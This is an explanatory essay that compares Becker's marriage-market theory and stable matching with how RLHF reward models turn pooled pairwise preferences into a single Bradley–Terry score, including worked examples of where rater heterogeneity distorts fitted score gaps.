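# Do shared rankings, as in matching markets, explain why preference data yields a single reward score?

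## Matching markets, reward models and the question that joins them

A matching market is a market in which people have to choose each other. Marriage is the standard example, because being willing to pay the going price isn't enough to get a spouse. In AI training, a reward model is a program that gives each answer to a prompt one number, and developers fit it to records of which answers people preferred. An assumption about agreement connects the two. Gary Becker, whose 1973 work opened the economic study of marriage, showed that when everyone ranks partners the same way, the highest-ranked people pair with each other. Reward models combine many people's choices into one score per answer, as if those people also shared a ranking. A shared ranking may be why the single score works, or the method may produce a single score whether or not people agree.

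### Stable matchings, shared rankings and personal taste

A two-sided market has two groups, and members of each look for partners in the other. Examples are women and men in the textbook model of marriage, medical interns and hospitals, and children and schools. In *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010) analyse a dating site as a two-sided market. Their model assumes nontransferable utility, which means that partners cannot compensate one another to change who matches with whom.

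A matching is a list of couples. It is stable if no two people would both leave their partners for each other. Suppose Ana is with Eli and Bea is with Dan, but Ana and Dan prefer each other to their partners. That matching is unstable.

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure in 1962 that always finds a stable matching. One side proposes to the other. If the women propose, each starts with her favourite man. Each man with several proposals holds on to the one he likes best and turns down the rest. The women he turned down propose to the next name on their lists, and a man may drop the proposal he holds if a better one arrives. When the rejections stop, the couples are final. The matching is stable because if Ana still prefers Dan to her partner, she must already have proposed to Dan, and he must have turned her down for someone he likes more, so he has no reason to leave his partner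 for her. The procedure uses only the order of each person's list, so it makes no difference whether Ana prefers Dan to Eli slightly or strongly.

Now let three women give (invented) marks out of ten to three men.

| | Dan | Eli | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Bea | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Cleo | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 8 | 7 | 3 |

If Bea's marks were the same as the other two women's, all three would share a ranking of Dan, then Eli, then Finn. Economists call such preferences "vertical". But Bea puts Eli first. Her marks differ from the average by −2 for Dan and +2 for Eli, and this deviation is her personal taste, which the others do not share. Economists call this part of her preference "horizontal". Hitsch and colleagues give the example of wanting a partner similar to oneself, which leads different people to prefer different partners.

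The bottom row of the table gives each man's average across the three women. These averages put the men in a definite order, even though the women have no shared ranking.

Couples are similarly ambiguous evidence of a shared ranking. The most educated people end up together if everyone wants the most educated partner available, but also if everyone wants a partner with an education like their own. Hitsch and colleagues make this point about sorting in marriage, and it is a reason for caution about AI raters too. A result that a shared ranking would produce is weak evidence of one until other explanations are ruled out.

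### How a reward model learns from choices

Developers usually build a reward model as the middle step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard sequence. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. Finally, they let the language model, now called the "policy", produce its own answers, and adjust it so that its answers earn more reward without making it too different from the model trained in the first step.

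To produce preference data, a rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write each record as a triplet (x, y⁺, y⁻), for the prompt, the winning answer and the losing one. The triplet doesn't identify the rater, so when a developer combines triplets from many raters, the pooled comparisons don't show who made which choice.

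To get from choices to scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score r and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ equals one half when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as r(a) rises further above r(b). If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a wins about 73 of 100 comparisons.

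Fitting works in reverse, from choices to scores. The developer trains a neural network that computes a score from the prompt and the answer, adjusting its weights to minimise the average log-loss. For a single comparison, the log-loss is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). In the example, it is 0.31 if the rater picked a and 1.31 if the rater picked b, so less likely choices produce a larger loss. If raters picked a in 73 of 100 comparisons, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the gap between the scores is almost exactly 1. A wider gap would reduce the loss on the 73 choices for a, but increase the loss on the 27 choices for b by more in total.

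The fitted gap is 1 whether those 73 choices came from a hundred raters who all found the decision close and leaned towards a, or from 73 people who would always pick a and 27 who would always pick b.

### An order is less than a score

A ranking puts a above b and b above c. Scores also show how far apart they are. The scores 2, 1, 0 and 10, 1, 0 for a, b and c give the same ranking, but under the Bradley–Terry formula a beats b 73 percent of the time with the first set and more than 99.9 percent of the time with the second. As Pukdee and colleagues note, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

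The gaps also have to add up. If a beats b 73 percent of the time and b beats c 73 percent of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap from a to c is 2 and a has to beat c 88 percent of the time. The exact condition, as Pukdee and colleagues state it, is that the odds of a over b equal h(a)/h(b), where h assigns one positive number to each answer to the prompt. Bradley–Terry is therefore a stronger assumption than a shared order, because raters could agree perfectly that a is better than b and b better than c and still choose in proportions that break this rule.

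None of this would matter much if training used only the order, as Gale and Shapley's procedure does. It uses the gaps. In the standard objective that Raheja and Pochhi set out, the policy maximises its expected reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model it started as. The best policy under that objective has a closed form:

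π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and β is 1, a reward gap of 1 makes the trained policy give the better answer about 2.7 times as often as the worse one, and a gap of 3 makes it about 20 times as often. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every gap. These changes leave the order of the answers the same but make the finished model behave very differently.

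With no penalty, the best policy for a given prompt always gives the top-scoring answer, no matter how far ahead of the second-best it is. The size of the gap still matters in practice because one network has to answer every prompt. When it can't do best on all of them, a gain of 3 on one prompt outweighs a loss of 1 on another.

### What human comparisons still do in 2026

Pairwise choices by people are now one training signal among several. For mathematics and code, developers often use checkable rewards, where a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the tests. AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model. This avoids the slow work of collecting human labels, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version, guides that feedback with written principles. Rubrics divide quality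 into explicit criteria, and a model scores the answer on each. Where no automatic check exists, rubrics and pairwise preferences are the two dominant forms of supervision, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026).

Some developers have greatly reduced their use of human comparisons. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every reinforcement learning prompt has a programmatic check, so the developers needed no reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to check, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek replaced conventional scalar reward models with rubrics and a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons about an answer before scoring it. DeepSeek still needed a small, varied set of human annotations. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports using an existing open reward model and collecting no new labels.

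Others have kept the comparisons and changed the model that learns from them. Nvidia trained the generative reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) partly on two collections of human preferences, arguing that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) again used an RLHF stage alongside checkable rewards. Its reward model takes two answers, writes the strengths and weaknesses of each, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the pair.

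The largest American developers disclose less. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve the company's models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data as part of the post-training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning for reasoning and doesn't mention human comparisons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) concludes that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, with little transparency about how they do it. Some leading laboratories clearly still use human comparisons, but how much they rely on them is hard to judge from outside.

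Training reward models on preference data made the single score standard, but developers who use rubrics instead generally produce one too. They combine the marks on separate criteria into one scalar reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes, and somebody has to decide how much each criterion counts. Human preferences can influence this stage as well. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses people's preferences between reports to train the model that writes the rubrics.

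### Three questions in one

"Do shared rankings explain the single score?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether a shared ranking is enough to give a single reward score. If every rater put the answers in the same order, countless sets of scores would fit that order. The ranking alone does not determine which set has the right gaps between scores for training a policy.

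Another question is whether raters must share a ranking for preference data to yield a single score. The average row for Dan, Eli and Finn suggests that they need not, and Pukdee and colleagues give a more formal reason to doubt it. They prove that when choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, minimising the log-loss still leads to the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the data, with more weight on the pairs that raters compared more often, so the fit produces scores whether or not the raters agree.

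The last question is whether raters in fact share a ranking, or something close to one. Mathematics cannot settle this because it is an empirical question. Raters might agree on nearly everything, even though the fitting procedure would have returned a score without their agreement.

There are three views of the single reward score. The first is that a shared ranking explains it, because raters mostly recognise the same quality in answers and the score measures that quality. The second is that pooling produces it, because fitting one number per answer to many people's combined choices will always give one number per answer. The third is that the score misrepresents raters who differ, because it is used to represent all of them but matches the preferences of only some. The second and third views are compatible. The first and second conflict only over what explains the score, since someone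 who thinks pooling explains it can still accept that raters largely agree.

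## What Becker proved, and what carries over to raters

Becker proved two results about who marries whom, and only one of them depends on a shared ranking. The results differ in whether partners can compensate each other. *A Theory of Marriage* (Becker 1974, a reprint of the 1973 paper) treats a couple as a small producer. The couple's output, Z, is a single quantity that combines everything they get from living together, such as meals, children, companionship and health. Each person has a trait, such as intelligence, that raises the output of any couple they join.

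### Partners who can pay each other

Suppose first that a couple can divide its output however it likes. Economists call this transferable utility, because one partner can give a unit to the other without any loss. Becker showed that a matching is then stable only if it produces the largest possible total output across all couples.

A small example with two women and two men shows why. On each side, one person is of type 1 and the other is of type 3. A woman of type x and a man of type y produce √(x + y) as a couple.

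| Couples | Output of each couple | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 with 3, and 1 with 1 | 2.45 and 1.41 | 3.86 |
| 3 with 1, and 1 with 3 | 2 and 2 | 4 |

Suppose like has married like. However the couples divide their output, the four people have 3.86 between them, while the two possible mixed couples would produce 2 each, or 4 in total. So in at least one mixed pair, the man and the woman now receive less than 2 between them. They could both be better off if they left their partners and produced 2 together, so the like-with-like matching is unstable.

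The mixed couples are stable if each type 3 takes 1.25 and each type 1 takes 0.75, because nobody can then gain by leaving. The two 3s receive 2.5 in total but would produce only 2.45 as a couple, and the two 1s receive 1.5 in total but would produce only 1.41.

Everyone in this example is a more productive partner the higher their type, yet the best do not pair with the best. The reason is that a better partner is worth more to the low types. Swapping a partner of type 1 for one of type 3 adds 0.59 to what a type 1 can produce and only 0.45 to what a type 3 can produce, so the 1s outbid the 3s. If a better partner added more to the output of the high types, they would win the bidding and assortative matching would follow. Becker writes this condition, with A_m and A_f for the man's and the woman's trait, as

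∂²Z / ∂A_m ∂A_f > 0

and calls traits that satisfy it complements. Later economists say that the output function is supermodular.

Becker expected most traits to be complements, including education and height, but made an exception for wages. A low earner gives up less pay by working at home, so a couple gains from combining one high wage with one low one. In a 1967 survey, husbands' and wives' wages instead had a positive partial correlation, 0.32 for white couples and 0.24 for black couples. But the sample included only couples in which both partners worked, and Becker cites a calculation by Gregg Lewis that the correlation across all couples would be about −0.25.

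Becker also denied that the theory assumed transferable utility. Chiappori (2015), in *Gary Becker's Contribution to the Economics of Matching and Marriage*, points out that this is a mistake. If both partners care only about how much they get of one good, and their shares add up to the total, then utility is transferable by definition. But the theory doesn't need the single good. Chiappori shows that incomes are also complements in a household that buys one good for private use and another that everyone in it enjoys, with no home production.

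### Partners who cannot

If the same four people must instead split output equally, a type 3 gets 1.22 with another type 3 and 1 with a type 1, so the 3s choose each other. The 1s are left with each other and get 0.71 each. Either of them would accept less than half to pair with a type 3, but the fixed split prevents them from offering that. The couples therefore change, even though the people and what each pair can produce stay the same.

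Becker's own illustration has the same structure. The better man and the better woman produce 9 together, and the other two produce 4, for a total of 13. If each of the better two pairs with one of the others instead, the couples produce 8 and 7, for a total of 15. These mixed couples form when partners can make transfers to each other, but when shares are fixed, the couple that produces 9 forms first and the other two are left to pair with each other.

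The result usually quoted is the general one for fixed shares, and its proof works from the top down. Suppose there are as many men as women, and everyone would rather marry than stay single. All the women rank the men in the same order, and all the men rank the women in the same order, with no ties. If a matching doesn't pair the top man with the top woman, they would both rather marry each other, so the matching is unstable. Every stable matching must therefore include this couple. The same argument then applies to the highest-ranked man and woman among those who remain, and so on down both lists. Each step allows only one couple, so at most one matching can be stable.

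That matching is stable. For example, the second-ranked man won't leave for the fifth-ranked woman, because he is matched with the second-ranked woman and prefers her. For any man and woman who are not a couple, the higher-ranked of the two has the same reason to stay.

The proof relies on the men agreeing on how to rank the women and the women agreeing on how to rank the men. Suppose instead that three women all rank Dan above Eli and Eli above Finn, but the men's tastes differ. There is still only one stable matching: Dan marries the woman he likes best, Eli marries his favourite of the other two, and Finn marries the third. But because the men don't share a ranking of the women, we can't say that the best men married the best women.

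Chiappori and Salanié (2015) stress in *The Econometrics of Matching Models* that neither of Becker's conditions implies the other. The √(x + y) example has a shared ranking without complementarity. For the reverse case, suppose a couple produces 10 − (x − y)² and splits it equally. The traits are complements, but each person does best with a partner of their own type, so a person of type 1 and a person of type 3 rank the other side in opposite orders.

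### When finding a partner takes time

Both results assume that people can survey the whole market without spending time or effort. *The Marriage Model with Search Frictions* (Smith, 2006) drops that assumption but keeps the fixed payoffs and the shared ranking. Single people meet at random, one at a time, and prefer a given payoff sooner rather than later. Each sets a threshold and accepts anyone above it. Since people now accept a range of partners, Smith redefines assortative matching to mean that higher types set higher thresholds.

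Agreement on the order no longer guarantees this. A high type may gain more from waiting for a better partner, but may also lose more by staying single. We can return to √(x + y) with equal shares and assume that a single person gets nothing. Each person chooses between a type 1 partner for certain and a gamble that gives a type 3 partner with probability p and nobody otherwise. A type 1 prefers the gamble if p is above 0.71, but a type 3 needs p to be above 0.82. At p = 0.75, the type 1 holds out for the better partner and the type 3 settles, even though they rank partners identically.

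Smith's condition for sorting compares proportional gains. Write f(x, y) for the payoff that type x gets from type y. For any x₂ above x₁ and y₂ above y₁, sorting follows if

f(x₂, y₂) · f(x₁, y₁) > f(x₁, y₂) · f(x₂, y₁)

which means that a better partner multiplies a high type's payoff by more than a low type's. The name for this is log-supermodularity, since it is the complementarity condition applied to the logarithm of f. In the running example a better partner multiplies the payoff of a type 1 by 1.41 and that of a type 3 by 1.22, so the condition fails.

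For payoffs that rise with the partner's type, the condition is stricter than complementarity. With f = xy + x + y, moving from a type 1 partner to a type 3 partner raises a type 1's payoff from 3 to 7 and a type 3's from 7 to 15. The higher type gains more in absolute terms but proportionally less. When Smith simulated a market with this payoff function, most types had thresholds that fell as their own type rose. The condition is stricter because searching uses up time. If each round of search instead cost a fixed fee, ordinary complementarity would be enough, a result Smith credits to Peter Morgan's 1995 work.

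When the two sides of the inequality are always equal, everyone has the same preferences over gambles as well as the same ranking. This happens, for example, when the payoff depends only on the partner's type. The market then divides into blocks, in which the top group marry only each other, the next group do the same, and so on down. Smith regards this outcome as pathological and knows of no documented case.

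The distinction between sharing a ranking and sharing preferences over gambles also applies to reward scores. Training raises a policy's expected reward, so the scores have to assign values to gambles between answers. Suppose two raters both rank a above b and b above c. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 make b exactly as good as a coin toss between a and c. Scores of 10, 1 and 0 give the coin toss an expected score of 5, compared with 1 for b. The raters could agree on every comparison and still disagree about the coin toss, but a single set of scores values it the same way for both. Pairwise comparisons can't directly show how either rater values the coin toss, because raters choose between two definite answers rather than gambles.

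### Couples are weak evidence of preferences

People could sort by education because they share a ranking of partners or because they want partners like themselves. The same ambiguity arises with types 1 and 3. If a couple of types x and y produces 10 − (x − y)² and splits it equally, 3s pair with 3s and 1s with 1s, just as they did under a shared ranking without transfers. In *Targeted Search in Matching Markets*, Cheremukhin, Restrepo-Echavarria and Tutino (2017) point out more generally that the two kinds of preference lead to identical stable matchings when search is free.

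Inheritance can also produce similar couples. *Assortative Mating Is a Natural Consequence of Heritable Variation in Preferences* describes a simulation of 100 generations in which agents inherit both traits and preferences for traits. Agents choose partners with the traits they prefer, so their children tend to inherit a trait together with a preference for it. After enough generations, agents who have a trait tend to prefer partners who have it too, so similar agents pair up even though preferences differ from agent to agent.

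Becker recognized that the positive correlation between spouses' wages might mean couples could not divide their output freely, in which case the fixed-shares result would apply. He concluded that the evidence on couples was not yet enough to choose between the two assumptions. Later theory suggests that such evidence can never be enough on its own. Chiappori and Salanié report a proof that if some preferences could produce a pattern of couples with transfers, some preferences could also produce it without them.

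Even someone who knows that a shared ranking exists can learn only part of it from data on couples. *Latent indices in assortative matching models* (Diamond and Agarwal, 2017) studies markets where everyone on one side agrees on the quality of everyone on the other, and the best match with the best. Quality is the sum of a part that researchers can observe, such as education, and a part that only the participants can see. The researchers try to recover both parts from data on who matched with whom.

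They can find out which combinations of observed traits are equally attractive, because people with equally attractive traits end up with the same spread of partners. They can't tell whether a trait is attractive or unattractive. If large firms employ older workers, size and age may both be desirable or both be undesirable, and somebody has to decide which from outside knowledge. Nor can they tell how much the hidden part of quality matters on each side. Diamond and Agarwal prove this with a case in which every component follows a normal distribution and the observed parts have a variance of 1. The data then depend only on the product

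κ = (1 + σ_ε²)(1 + σ_η²)

where σ_ε² and σ_η² are the variances of the hidden parts on the two sides. Take κ = 4, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between partners' observed traits. Hidden variances of 1 and 1 fit, and then observed traits account for half of quality on both sides. Hidden variances of 3 and 0 fit equally well, and then observed traits account for a quarter of quality on one side and all of it on the other. No amount of data on one-to-one matches from a single market of this kind will separate the two cases.

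If each firm hires at least two workers, researchers can recover how quality is distributed on both sides, because each colleague's observed traits give another noisy measurement of the quality of worker the firm attracts. This helps in studying medical residencies and schools, but not monogamous marriage. It also doesn't test whether participants share a ranking, because the model assumes they do.

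Models that allow for personal taste have similar limits. According to Chiappori and Salanié, Yu-Wei Hsieh showed that one such model can fit any table of who married whom in a single market, so researchers can prove it wrong only by comparing several markets. Konrad Menzel found that in very large markets without transfers, researchers can infer from who marries whom the sum of what two partners get from each other's observed traits, but not how much each gets. Fox and Yang (2012) add that researchers need data on people who stayed single to fully recover the unobserved value of particular matches.

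Cheremukhin and colleagues propose a way around the problem, using a model in which people choose how precisely to target potential partners and greater precision takes more effort. If everyone prefers their own kind, interest tends to be mutual and couples stay sorted. If everyone shares a ranking, they all pursue the same few people despite the low odds, and couples are much more mixed. The researchers can then infer preferences from the pattern of matches, and they apply the model to marriages in the United States by income, age and education. How reliable this is depends on whether people search as the model assumes.

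Researchers can estimate preferences better by observing whom people choose than by observing who ends up together. Online dating sites record whom each user looked at and contacted, including people who never replied, and Hitsch and colleagues estimated preferences from these records. The method still requires assuming that users don't avoid approaching people they consider out of reach.

### From partners to answers

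A reward model's data are much more like these clicks than like marriages. A student may attend a college because one she preferred turned her down, so her enrolment doesn't reveal her first choice. A rater can pick whichever answer they prefer, so they have no reason to settle for a worse one. In this respect comparisons are clearer evidence of preferences than couples are, although pooling them discards the record of whose preferences they were.

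Becker's theory cannot explain why a single reward score should be enough to describe an answer, because it starts by assuming that each person has a single type, expressed as a number, and that everyone prefers higher types. From these assumptions, the theorem derives which couples form. A reward model works in the other direction, inferring numbers from choices.

The assumption is strong even for marriage and work. Safak (2020), in *Matching Multidimensional Types*, considers firms and workers who each have a cognitive and a social skill. One firm has 10 of each and the other has 20 of each. One worker has 10 cognitive and 20 social, and the other has the reverse. Matching the stronger firm with the worker who is better at cognitive tasks pairs high with high on cognitive skill but high with low on social skill, and the other matching does the opposite. "Best with best" is therefore undefined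 until someone decides how to weigh the two skills. Answers also have several qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, and raters who agree on each quality can still weigh them differently.

The theorem's conclusion has no counterpart either. Answers have no preferences about who reads them, so only the raters' side of the market exists, and the proof needs both. The search model of Cheremukhin and colleagues shows exactly what drops out. A woman's best strategy there is to approach each man with a probability proportional to

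exp(payoff × chance that he approaches her / cost of search)

The formula for the best policy in RLHF contains almost the same expression, exp(reward / β), with β in place of the search cost. It omits the probability that the other person returns the approach. A dater has to discount an attractive partner who is unlikely to be interested, but a policy has no such reason to discount a good answer.

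Training bears a looser resemblance to Becker's result with transfers. A market with transfers reaches the largest total output, and RLHF pushes a policy towards the largest average reward. But the market gets there because people who would lose from a change can demand payment before they agree to it. Raters whose favourite answer loses out are not compensated, and the developer chooses the average as the target without any bargaining among raters.

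Scarcity is the largest difference between marriage markets and raters, because it reverses the effect of agreement. Only one woman can marry Dan, so a shared ranking makes the women compete, and differences in taste reduce the competition. The top-down proof depends on scarcity, since each couple leaves the market before the next one forms. An answer stays available however many people receive it, so if raters all put the same answer first, a policy can give it to everyone. If they disagree, a system could in principle give different people different answers, and a conflict arises only when a developer trains one policy on one score to serve them all.

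## The view that a shared ranking explains the single score

The assumption behind Becker's theorem might apply to AI answers, even though the theorem itself doesn't. If answers differ in one underlying quality and every rater prefers more of it, a reward score could measure that quality. The raters don't have to be alike. One may care a great deal about an improvement that another barely notices, and all of them may sometimes pick the worse answer by mistake.

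### From one quality to one order

Let uᵢ(y) be rater i's utility for an answer y. Utility rises with the answer's quality at a rate that can differ between raters, but every rater's utilities put the answers in the same order. Because of random error, rater i picks y over z with probability σ(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(z)), so each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The pooled probability that y beats z is the average of these probabilities across raters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same set-up but lets raters have any utilities.

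The pooled chances then satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) defines this as the options having an order in which a higher option is at least as likely as a lower one to beat any given opponent. If the order from highest to lowest is a, b, c, the chance of choosing a over c must be at least as high as both the chance of choosing a over b and the chance of choosing b over c.

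To prove this, take any rater who ranks a above b and b above c. For that rater,

uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(c) > uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b) and uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(c) > uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(c)

The logistic function rises with the gap, so the rater is more likely to choose a over c than to make either of the other two choices. This holds for every rater, so it also holds for the average. The same argument works for any opponent and any number of answers. It requires only that a bigger gap makes the better answer more likely to win, so raters can also differ in how error-prone they are.

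A fitted score recovers this order if raters compare every pair equally often. Shah and Wainwright (2015) point out in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* that a higher-ranked answer has at least as high an average win rate, because it does at least as well against each opponent. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that with equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry scores put answers in the order of their average win rates. When the loss is at its lowest, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with an answer's score, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

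A shared ranking is enough for the reward model to put the answers in the agreed order, even if the pooled choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### The right order with the wrong gaps

The pooled choices generally won't follow that model. For example, two raters might both rank a above b above c, but one sees a big difference where the other sees a small one.

| | a over b | b over c | a over c |
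|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's utility gap | 3 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Rater 2's utility gap | 0.2 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Pooled chance | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Bradley–Terry prediction from the first two pairs | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Bradley–Terry fit to all three pairs | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

A pooled probability of 75 percent corresponds to a score gap of 1.1. Two such gaps add up to 2.2, which implies that a beats c 90 percent of the time, but both raters have a gap of 3.2 and choose a over c 96 percent of the time. If the reward model fits all three pairs equally, the fitted gaps are about 1.28, 1.28 and 2.57, and all three predicted probabilities are slightly off.

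Dong and colleagues give a general test for this problem. The test converts each pooled chance into the score gap that would produce it, then adds the gaps from a to b, b to c and c back to a. If the total is not zero, no set of scores can reproduce all three chances. Here the total is 1.1 + 1.1 − 3.2, or about −1. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of different Bradley–Terry raters.

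The error matters because training uses the gaps between scores. With β at 1 and a reference model that gives a and c equally often, a policy trained on either rater's own utilities would give a about 25 times as often as c. If it were trained on the fitted scores, it would give a about 13 times as often as c.

The fitted scores can also lead training to reject a change that both raters would welcome. Suppose there is a second, equally common prompt with two answers, and each rater prefers the better one by a gap of 3. The reward model fits that gap exactly because both raters share it. An adjustment to the policy then replaces c with a on the first prompt, but replaces the better answer with the worse one on the second. Each rater gains 3.2 and loses 3, so both are better off. By the fitted scores, the adjustment gains 2.57 and loses 3, so training would avoid it even though the scores put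 every answer in the right order.

This example assumes that the utilities behind the raters' choices also measure how they would trade off one prompt against another. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't confirm this assumption, because people with the same ranking can value gambles differently, as in Smith's model.

Differences in care alone also distort the gaps. In the model used by *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), raters share one set of scores, but each sometimes chooses at random instead of following them. If everyone chooses at random on a fifth of comparisons, a true gap of 1 looks like 0.78 in the pooled data, and a true gap of 2 looks like 1.42, so the larger gap shrinks proportionally more. A developer who knows which rater made each choice can estimate each rater's care and correct for it, but pooling discards that information.

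### How well the assumptions fit real choices

Shah and colleagues report that experiments have repeatedly rejected Bradley–Terry and similar models, but they quote one study's conclusion that strong stochastic transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". They also show how one person's choices can have a clear order but no consistent scores. In their example, a buyer always takes the more fuel-efficient of two cars if the difference is large, and otherwise usually takes the more comfortable one. Car 1 beats car 2 six times in eight, and car 3 beats car 4 five times in eight. If scores explained these choices, the gap between 1 and 2 would be bigger than the gap between 3 and 4, so 1 would beat 3 more often than 2 beats 4. But 2 always beats 4, because it uses so much less fuel, while 1 beats 3 only seven times in eight.

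Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets and rejected it on all of them. One was Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models. On that dataset, Elo ratings, which give each language model one number, still predicted votes about as well as a method that tracked a separate win rate for every pair of language models. Their average log-losses were 0.661 and 0.662, respectively. But this is only modest support for the single score, because Elo ratings rate language models across many prompts, not individual answers. Random guessing would have a loss of 0.693, so neither method predicted individual votes well.

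Strong stochastic transitivity in pooled choices wouldn't show that raters share a ranking either. Ana, Bea and Cleo don't share one, since Bea prefers Eli to Dan. If each woman always chooses the man she marked higher, Dan beats Eli two times in three and both always beat Finn, so the pooled choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

### When a fitted score gets the order wrong

The argument that a shared ranking is enough also depends on raters comparing every pair equally often. Suppose the raters with gaps of 3 and 0.2 are given another answer, t, which both like more than a by 0.1. They compare only t with b, b with c, and a with c. They choose t over b 77 percent of the time, which gives a score gap of 1.18, and b over c adds another 1.11, so t is 2.29 above c. But a beats c 96 percent of the time, which puts it 3.2 above c. The reward model therefore scores a well above t, although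 both raters prefer t. Tang and colleagues also warn that uneven match-ups can produce the wrong order even when strong stochastic transitivity holds.

It also matters which raters compare which pairs. Suppose careful raters compare a with b and b with c, and choose the better answer 95 percent of the time. Careless raters compare a with c, and choose a only 60 percent of the time. The pooled data then violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though all the raters have the same ranking.

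The order is still recoverable with these careful and careless raters because they compared every pair. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, assume only that there is one ranking and that each rater is more likely than not to follow it on any pair. Their method looks for the order that matches the most recorded choices. They show that, with enough comparisons of each pair, the share of pairs placed in the wrong order falls to zero. The method can't settle the example with t, where nobody compared a with either t or b, because several orders match the recorded choices equally well. It also gives only an order, and finding the best one exactly is computationally hard when there are many options.

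A reward model can also fail because its formula is too simple. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, consider three answers described by a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear score multiplies that feature by a weight, so it can only rise or fall as the feature increases. If the feature is length and everyone prefers the medium-length answer, no linear score will rank that answer first.

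Even when a linear score could express the shared order, fitting may not find it. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show this with a single rater in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. To put numbers on their example, suppose the rater values an answer at half its first feature plus all of its second. Answer a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01), so the rater's utilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.005, and c ranks above b. If the size of the weights is limited, the best-fitting linear score puts nearly all the weight on the first feature and ranks c below b. This happens because a differs much more from b and c than they differ from each other, so the comparisons with a affect the loss far more than the comparison between b and c.

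With several raters, disagreement about other pairs can limit the weights in the same way, even if the developer sets no limit. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a reward function can still reverse unanimous preferences when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network. They also show that a linear score respects unanimity under idealised conditions, where the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), which first identified the problem for linear scores, notes that it disappears if the reward function can take any form. Actual reward models are large networks that learn their own features, so these results don't show how often such models reverse unanimous preferences.

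### Who relies on a shared ranking

Shirali and colleagues call the idea that one reward function can represent everyone's preferences the "preference homogeneity assumption". They find it in RLHF and in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers mostly make the assumption by default, since the reward in their formulas depends on the prompt and the answer but not on the rater. OpenAI hired about 40 labelers for its InstructGPT models, but its paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the difference between two rewards as the log odds that "a human labeler" will prefer one answer to the other.

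OpenAI tested whether what it learned from some raters applied to others. It hired a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data, and they also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. It also divided its original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4 percent of choices by the raters they had trained on and 69.6 percent by the group left out. If they had mainly learned the quirks of particular raters, the drop should have been much larger.

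But raters could have lasting differences in taste and still produce this result. If each group had a similar mix of people who like short answers and people who like long ones, a score learned from four groups would work just as well on the fifth. The test shows only that the groups resemble each other, not that the people in them share a ranking.

Some statistical models explicitly assume a shared ranking. Zhang and Chen apply their model to tennis results and to people's preferences among types of sushi. The assumption is reasonable for tennis, where the better player should usually win. It is harder to accept for sushi, because it rules out anyone who reliably prefers the less popular of two types.

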